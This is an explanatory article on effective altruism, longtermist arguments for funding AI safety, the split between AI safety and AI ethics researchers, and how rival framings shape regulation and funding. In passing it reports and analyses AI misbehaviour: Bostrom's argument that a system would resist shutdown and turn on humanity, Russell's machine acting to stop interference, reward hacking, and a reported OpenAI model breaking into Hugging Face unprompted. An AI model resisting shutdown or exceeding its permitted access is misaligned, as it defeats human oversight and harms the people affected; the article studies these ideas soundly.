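# Effective altruism and the contest over which AI risks lawmakers hear about

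## Effective altruism and the two research communities that warn about AI

Effective altruism is a movement and donor network that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It began among philosophers at Oxford who wanted to help the world's poorest people. Over the following decade, many of its members came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end human civilisation or permanently damage it, and donors linked to the movement began to fund research and policy work on that danger. Another group of researchers studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Since about 2023, the two groups have competed for lawmakers' attention, mainly in the United States but also in Britain and the European Union. Companies and investors who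 want little regulation have argued against both groups.

### From a giving pledge to the far future

Effective altruism grew out of Giving What We Can, a society that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in late 2009. Its members promise a tenth of their lifetime income to charities that do the most good with it. Ord drew on ethicists such as Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that a distant stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's. According to Giving What We Can's *Our History*, 64 people joined within a year and together pledged $21 million. The University of Oxford (2022) put the pledges at more than $2.5 billion, from over 7,000 people in 95 countries. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists over 9,000 signatories by December 2024. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a new group that gives career advice, came together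 under one charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The early method suited problems with good data, such as malaria, where insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000. Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority, applies the same method to future people as well. Singer had argued that distance in space makes no moral difference, and longtermists say the same of distance in time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. If the two should come first, then people who do not yet exist count in full, and there could be a great many of them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, go further and argue that effects on the far future are the most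 important feature of what people do today. Many effective altruists never adopted longtermism and still give to global health or animal welfare.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that nobody can predict the effects of most decisions, including most donations, a thousand years out. They make an exception for decisions that affect whether the world enters a "persistent state", a condition that tends to last once it begins. Human extinction is one such state. Rule by an AI system could be another, since software can copy itself and does not age. They describe two ways this could happen. A system could escape human control and take power for its own ends, or an authoritarian government could build a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone else and use it to make its rule permanent. Because humanity might survive in either case, the argument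 also holds for people who see no loss in future generations never being born.

### The sum that made AI a priority

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI:

- Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years (ten million centuries), with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 0.001 × 10,000,000 × 10 billion, or 100 trillion.
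- Suppose £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. That is worth 100 trillion ÷ 100,000, or one billion lives: a life for every pound.
- A £10,000 donation therefore does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best charities that help people now save about four for the same money.

The 0.001% comes from two further guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion, well spent, would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They deliberately set the first figure low, citing a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. They have no comparable evidence for the second, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety spending achieves.

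The standard objection, which philosophers call the problem of fanaticism, is that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit should not outweigh everything else. Someone who follows expected value would give up the certainty of saving a thousand people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, because the gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill count this among the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They answer that any consistent rule for ignoring such gambles has absurd results of its own, such as refusing a vastly larger prize because the odds are slightly worse. They add that one in 100,000 is not so small, since people sensibly wear a helmet against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. That reply works for a government or a large foundation, but a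 person who gives £10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the objection may hold at that scale.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, instead disputes the figure of 100 trillion people. Humanity faces existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to its future, in every century, so the value of surviving one danger depends on how long humanity survives the later ones. Many longtermists put the total risk this century at 15 to 20%. If it stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect about four more centuries, which means 40 billion people. With that number in the AI calculation, the £10,000 donation saves about four lives, the same as a donation to the best conventional charities. Thorstad's own example is spending against pandemics, where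 the same correction raises the cost of saving a year of life, on one model, from at most $50 to at least $7,100. The result is awkward for longtermists, because the more dangerous they think future centuries will be, the less a single reduction in risk is worth. They can avoid it by accepting the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there.

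The case for worrying about AI does not depend on winning this argument. If the chance of catastrophe is the survey's 5% instead of 0.1%, and the guess that £1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred is right, the £10,000 saves about 40 of the eight billion people alive today. That is ten times as many as the best conventional charities would save. At 0.1%, it saves less than one. For someone with no interest in the far future, the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is and whether money can help prevent it.

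### Safety researchers, ethics researchers and the opponents of regulation

AI safety researchers work mainly on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a 2016 paper that restated their worries as engineering problems. One of those problems is "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer easily check. Effective altruism has strongly influenced the field, although many people who work in the field have no tie to the movement.

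AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. Their field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If a hiring program keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher tends to ask what goal the program actually learned, and what a far more capable system with the same flaw would do. An ethics researcher tends to ask whose past decisions went into the training data, who is losing work because of the program, and who can be held to account. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice.

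Ethics researchers, including some who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", make the distraction argument that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money and legislation away from present harms. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The names "safety" and "ethics" also cause problems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. Likewise, using "ethics" for only one side overlooks that longtermism is a position in ethics.

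The companies and investors who oppose regulation are a looser group. Bristow and colleagues list venture capitalists and start-ups, large technology companies, libertarians, and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. The Trump administration has sided with these opponents for much of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that officials fear losing ground to China, and fear that slower AI development would bring down the stock market. Attacking effective altruism has become one way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation.

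The leading AI companies do not fit neatly into this group. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issued their own loud warnings in September 2026, and President Trump rejected an international slowdown. Such warnings can also benefit the companies that give them. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and steers regulators away from questions about copyright and surveillance. It can also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. These benefits explain why ethics researchers so often distrust the warnings, though they have no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

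### Four things that often run together

People arguing about effective altruism in politics tend to conflate four separate facts about a person: calling oneself an effective altruist, taking money from donors linked to the movement, fearing existential risk, and working at an AI company. These categories overlap, and some people fit all four. Forlini describes many adherents who went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind because they believed AI could help humanity and could also cause harm.

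Fear of the risk, however, has spread far beyond the movement. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. By comparison, about nine thousand people worldwide have signed the giving pledge. As early as 2021, Greaves and MacAskill listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those concerned. Conversely, an effective altruist who gives only to malaria charities may have no view on AI.

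Funding is weaker evidence of belief than either side tends to assume. A grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement, shows that the funder liked a proposal. The grant may shape what a think tank chooses to study, which is a fair concern, but it does not make the think tank's staff effective altruists. Working at an AI company does not make someone an effective altruist either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. Kasirzadeh herself studies both safety and ethics, and has an affiliation with Google DeepMind alongside a university post. Anyone who calls a bill the work of effective altruists therefore needs to specify which of the four connections they mean and show that it made a difference.

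### How far apart the two research communities are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labeled papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half if authors in groups of these sizes were paired at random.

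The 83.1% figure may make the split look deeper than it is, because it appears to leave out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of authors with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay inside their own group. These percentages are consistent with the 83.1% only if the calculation excludes mixed authors. (For each collaboration between safety and ethics authors, there would be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83%.) The 83.1% therefore describes only collaborations among safety and ethics specialists.

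The mixed group depends on imprecise keywords. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which a paper on fairness could easily use. Some of the mixed authors may be ethics researchers who described their methods in those terms, while others really do publish in both fields. The imprecise keywords also make the "pure" categories less reliable.

Roytburg and Miller's other prominent claim is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the groups. Their detailed results, however, count authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however its members are labelled, and only the difference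 of 1.7 percentage points has anything to do with safety and ethics.

The two communities are still somewhat separate. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships links 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are linked this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

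Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field, to see whether researchers who never write together still work on the same problems. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints, where much safety research first appears. They found that both fields study why AI systems produce the outputs they do, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, where training data comes from, and how people misuse AI. Their reasons differ, though, as ethics researchers tend to want explanations that a person can act on after an automated decision has gone against them, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Facial recognition and the lack of any means of appeal come up almost only in ethics papers, and self-improving systems and hidden "backdoors" in models almost only in safety papers.

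Open hostility is rare in this literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked some of the scores by hand. Only 32 papers, 26 from ethics and six from safety, set out to reject the other side's position. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't establish intent. A paper on hiring software may leave out superintelligence simply because it is a different subject.

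The quarrel is easier to find in open letters, newspapers and social media. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most capable models. More than 30,000 people signed. Ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues, who first posted their paper that December, argue that the press and social media have exaggerated the conflict, and that both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same policies. Their paper makes a case for cooperation but does not measure the conflict, and they acknowledge that some researchers reject any attempt to bring the groups together. They also describe a disagreement that goodwill will not resolve. Safety researchers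 generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think this is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future.

Researchers in both fields agree that current AI regulation is inadequate, but they disagree about what better rules should do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly treat regulation as a way to assign liability and hold companies to account, while safety papers mostly treat it as a way to make systems technically reliable. Similarly, on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ethics papers focus on who is accountable for them and safety papers on who might misuse them. Attempts at cooperation have not yet combined these agendas. Among the few papers that try to bring the fields together, 13 of 38 from safety discuss public oversight, such as audits and incident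 reports, but only one of 21 from ethics does. Ethics papers that attack the safety field discuss it more often, in seven of 26 cases.

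## "Stochastic parrot" and "superintelligence": two descriptions of AI and the laws each suggests

Part of the disagreement over regulation comes from two descriptions of AI. In 2021 two linguists and two computer scientists called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without knowing what they mean. On this description, people get hurt because they trust a system that understands nothing. The other description comes from philosophers and computer scientists who asked what a superintelligence would do with whatever goal it happened to have. The danger here is a system that is extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal. Lawmakers have reason to write quite different laws depending on which description they accept.

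### The parrots paper on meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict a missing word or character from the text around it. Bender and her colleagues argue that language pairs form with meaning, and that the training text contains only the form. A model trained on a million sentences about rain has learned which words tend to appear near "rain", but nothing in those sentences connects the word to weather.

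This seems to conflict with how well the models write. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could answer a question about a Russian mercenary leader with a fluent biography that included dates and postings. Bender and colleagues reply that readers supply the meaning themselves. People interpret language by imagining who is speaking and what that person believes and wants, and do so out of habit even when nobody is speaking. In 2015 Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, gave a captioning system a series of photographs of a massive explosion. The system commented on how great it was, Mitchell (2024) later told a Senate hearing.

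Bender and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and showed that the models had been relying on them. These experiments are good evidence about the models of 2019 and 2020. The broader claim, that no system trained only on text can learn meaning, depends on the argument about form.

The claim matters legally because it concerns accountability. A person who writes a false reference for a job applicant has to answer for it, whereas generated text can circulate with nobody responsible for it. Fluency makes this worse by hiding errors. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

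### Data, bias and energy

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the internet does not represent everyone, although developers often assumed it would. Each stage of collection, they say, favours people who are already well represented. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filtering narrows the sample further. The makers of one large dataset deleted every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, which also removed pages where gay people used some of those words about themselves.

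These figures cover only who writes online, so Bender and colleagues also cite tests of what models learn from that writing. BERT, a Google model from 2018, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues doubt that audits can find every such bias, because an auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and most auditors start from the categories in American discrimination law. They recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document.

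The energy claim relies on earlier estimates. A single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. A far larger estimate, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 57 years of an average person's emissions, is for an automated search through many possible model designs, so it overstates the emissions from training one model. Bender and colleagues are most concerned with who suffers the environmental harm. They ask whether people in the Maldives, threatened by rising seas, should suffer the effects of training ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language.

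Most of the paper's advice is for researchers. Law comes up near the end, mainly as an open question about whether policy could regulate how people use these models. The paper also makes no claim about the people who label and filter training data. Gebru later wrote about them with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli in Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that some earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax.

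### Gebru's exit from Google

The paper became famous before its publication because of a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said she would do so if the company met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

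Mitchell is listed on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Three other collaborators are not listed, but Bender names them in a set of lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021). *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, a 2023 news report, describes all four listed authors as pushed out of Google, but Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI outside the large companies.

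### The superintelligence argument

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with a warning much like Bender's, that people read human minds into machines. Bostrom gives the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that people might wrongly credit with intelligence. Bender and colleagues conclude that there is no mind in the machine, while Bostrom concludes that a truly intelligent machine need not share any human goals.

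Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a system could plan far better than any human but only use that ability to calculate digits of pi. If so, nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will become kind or wise. The thesis is only about what is possible, so engineers might still succeed in giving a system good goals, though Bostrom thinks a simple goal is probably easier to build in.

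The danger comes from his second thesis, "instrumental convergence", which holds that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine built to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay on, because it can't calculate more if people switch it off. It also has reasons to keep its goal unchanged, improve its reasoning and acquire resources. Even a modest goal may not limit this. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking its count to become more certain, and acquire more equipment to check with, as long as no other action served its goal better. The pi-calculating machine would cooperate with people while that served its goal, but would turn against them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits with humanity gone.

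Bostrom's argument is strongest for an AI system with no serious rivals. He concedes that competition between AI systems complicates the argument in ways nobody yet understands well. He also says little about how anyone would build such a system.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell connects the argument to ordinary engineering. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can state the objective exactly in a board game, but in the real world they will nearly always leave something out, and a more capable machine exploits the omission more thoroughly. It may also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell's account doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious, because humans supply the bad objective.

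Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of benefiting its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming the owner by 10 points. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner knows whether the action is good, only a good action goes ahead, and the average rises to 6 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, which is why Russell thinks fixed objectives are dangerous. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly, and Russell lists human irrationality among the unsolved problems.

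Even a working design would leave the question of how to make everyone use it. Russell expects companies to accept standards, since one firm's disaster would damage the whole industry, but he is less hopeful about stopping a criminal who removes the safeguards. He observes that governments have not stopped malware, and this would be a much larger version of the same problem.

In the same essay Russell calls the language systems of the time "brittle and often parrot-like" and says general-purpose AI still needs several breakthroughs. So in 2022 a person could accept both descriptions, "stochastic parrot" for the systems that existed and "superintelligence" for systems that might come later.

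### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which calls for a six-month pause, relies on both literatures. Its first footnote cites the parrots paper and a book by Bostrom together, as research showing that AI poses profound risks. The letter itself draws more on Bostrom. It warns of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the companies will not stop.

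Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell objected to the citation of their paper in the institute's letter calling for a pause on AI development. They replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks to identify generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the dangers they considered more urgent: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability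 and labour practices.

They also attacked the institute's philosophy. In a passage that the blogger Axbom (2023) reproduced, they called the institute a "longtermist organization" broadly aligned with a vision of posthumans colonising space. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." This complaint is about priorities, so it would hold even if the institute were right about the more distant danger.

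Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement proposes no law, so people who would have disagreed about what to do next could easily sign it.

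Critics made much the same objection as before. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that AI was more likely to damage society slowly, as social media had, and criticized the statement for not mentioning this. An article in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and fake pornography the real threat. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, had already acknowledged other harms in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that governments needed to confront extinction as they grappled with misinformation and malicious use.

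### Why the descriptions lead to different laws

If AI is a stochastic parrot, harm happens when someone uses it, and it happens repeatedly, to particular people. A court can award them compensation, and the prospect of paying it gives other companies a reason to be careful. Liability law can therefore address much of the harm, and audits and documentation help people prove their claims. Data rights let people object when a developer trains on their writing or photographs, and labour law protects the workers who label the data and those managed by the software.

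If AI could become a superintelligence, waiting for harm before acting makes little sense. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can pay only as much as it owns. Lawmakers therefore have to act before a model is released, or before it is trained. They can require a licence to build the most capable models, or require developers to pass tests before releasing them. A compute threshold limits these requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Lawmakers can also impose a pause, which stops training altogether.

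Russell gives another reason why companies might need the law to stop them. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view that if the head of a company refused to release its next system before solving the control problem, investors would fire that person and the company would go out of business. According to Russell, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Liability would not solve this, because each company would still fear falling behind.

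The two kinds of law can overlap. The pause letter also calls for liability and audits. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a letter proposing licensing to address both present and future harms. By contrast, the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing it until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

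The parrot description can also lead to strict limits on building models. If lawmakers required thorough documentation of all training data, as Bender and colleagues recommend, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would have to train on far less text. That could restrict them more than a six-month pause.

### A hiring tool and a frontier model

A program might rank job applicants using a small language model about the size of BERT. Bender and colleagues warn about this kind of use because the model's biases affect the decisions, and neither the employer nor the applicant can easily see it happening. A woman whom the program ranks too low may never learn why she got no interview. The parrot description suggests a law that would require that she be told software ranked her, make the vendor publish results for different groups, and let her sue.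 Published results would still miss a bias against, for example, people who had taken time off for illness, unless somebody thought to check for it.

Under the superintelligence description, a lawmaker has almost no reason to regulate the hiring program, which makes no plans and cannot escape anyone's control. A compute threshold would exclude it by a wide margin. Engineers commonly estimate training calculations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of word fragments in the training text. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶, roughly 300 times higher, so such a law would not have covered even GPT-3, one of the largest models that Bender and colleagues were worried about. BERT has about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The proposed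 pause would not have affected the hiring program either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the pause was not meant to stop the use of products already on the market.

On the parrot description, training a frontier model may cause harm before the developer releases it. Writers may have a claim because the developer copied their books, data workers because it underpaid them, and other people because it collected their personal information. None of these claims depends on what the model can do. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight American copyright cases over AI training, counts 142 such cases in total. The US government has supported the companies' argument that training is fair use. Amnesty International's *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026) argues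 that mass collection of online data violates privacy and makes the systems "unlawful by design".

A regulator who accepts the superintelligence description wants to know what the model could do if it escaped or if someone stole it. The regulator might require the developer to test whether the model can break into computers, copy itself or deceive its supervisors, though these tests would not show whose books the developer copied to train it. If the results are bad, the regulator might forbid the model's release.

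An employer can also connect the two products by sending its applicants' CVs to the frontier model. Both kinds of law would then apply to the same software, but neither would be enough alone, because a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still rank women too low, and one with a fair hiring record may still be able to break into computers.

### What has happened to the factual premises

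Language models have now done serious intellectual work, which many people took "parrot" to mean they never would. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. A proof that passes this check is correct whether or not a reader finds it convincing, whereas Bender and colleagues had said that coherence is in the eye of the beholder.

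A defender of the paper could partly answer that mathematics may be a very large example of a task that manipulating form can solve. Bender and colleagues had allowed that language models succeed at such tasks, and a proof checker works entirely on form, matching symbols against rules. This answer preserves the claim that the models have no access to meaning, but makes it much less useful to a lawmaker, because a system that can prove such theorems without understanding them might also find flaws in a bank's software in the same way.

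The paper's definition covers systems that learn by predicting text, but Gardels says developers now also train models with "verified rewards", which depend on whether the model achieved an objective. This takes them further from the definition of a parrot and closer to Russell's standard model. Gardels reports that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being told to. The incident shows that a capable system can cross a boundary its developers wanted it to respect. It is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, which would also require a system to defeat every attempt to stop it.

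In 2022 Russell thought it likely that researchers would move away from relying on deep learning (training large neural networks on data) and back towards systems built on logic and probability. That prediction was mistaken, but the argument about wrong objectives never depended on a particular kind of machine. He now says that most people he talks to believe humanity has less time before it loses control of AI than it needs to solve the control problem.

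The paper's claims about bias, documentation and accountability don't depend on the models being weak. A model that can prove theorems may still have learned from unrepresentative text, and somebody still has to answer for its mistakes. The later complaint about labour doesn't depend on weak models either. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) extends the criticism to people losing skills by relying too much on chatbots, and argues that the economic costs fall on marginalised groups.

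Ethics researchers do not have to deny recent progress to make these arguments, though some still question whether AI is a single technology. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term lumps together unrelated things, such as protein models, chess programs and face matching, partly for marketing. That is a fair warning to anyone drafting a law about "AI" in general, but it does not show how capable a particular model is. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has hurt itself by refusing to take AI seriously and leaving the debate about the technology's future to the right.

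### Positions that refuse the choice

Butterick thinks badly aligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but he dismisses stories about malignant machines as "primarily a vessel for fear" that does not help find realistic policies. His criticism applies more to films than to Russell, who also expects the trouble to come from badly specified objectives rather than malice.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, have developed a fuller alternative. In 2023 they answered the pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepts that misinformation, lost jobs and safety are real concerns but rejects the letter's account of them. Two years later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but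 are nothing like a separate species.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. They sort opinion by whether people take each of these seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the same is true of some of the industry's strongest critics, who think the main way to stay safe is to slow the technology down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit around them.

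Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. They agree with the sceptic about the delay, but ask how to speed up trials safely.

Their approach to risk also differs from licensing and pauses. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding misuse and accidents. For example, if AI makes it easier to break into hospital computers, a government could spend money on securing hospitals as well as on restricting models. This would protect people even from a model that no regulator had licensed. It would do little for the woman the hiring program ranked too low, and she would still need the kinds of law that ethics researchers propose.

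The position is most vulnerable to Russell's argument. Institutions slow AI down only while people can enforce their rules, and a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to evade those rules. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could bring such a system sooner, and they have begun testing whether it can. They find that AI is improving rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but that its performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

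## Who pays for AI policy work

The largest funder of policy work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other foundations pay for much of the work on AI's present harms, and AI companies pay their own lobbyists.

### From a Facebook fortune to a policy paper

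Moskovitz and Tuna launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give the fortune away, and Open Philanthropy began as the organisation that chose its grants. It now also advises other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and it invites people who can give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for causes such as AI safety and global health. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient.)

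*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) traces a $2.7 million grant that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022 to Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, to study AI governance. Rethink Priorities then funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began publishing research on frontier AI in September 2023. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that the institute was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a prominent Washington think tank whose people officials already knew and which had also received Open Philanthropy money. Another Open Philanthropy grantee, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

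Meetings with lawmakers are harder to trace to a grant. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch, but its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at universities but had since tried to distance himself from the movement. Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Neither organisation would therefore appear in Open Philanthropy's grant records. Counting every group whose founder had a past in the movement would include them, but would wrongly suggest that Open Philanthropy had paid for them.

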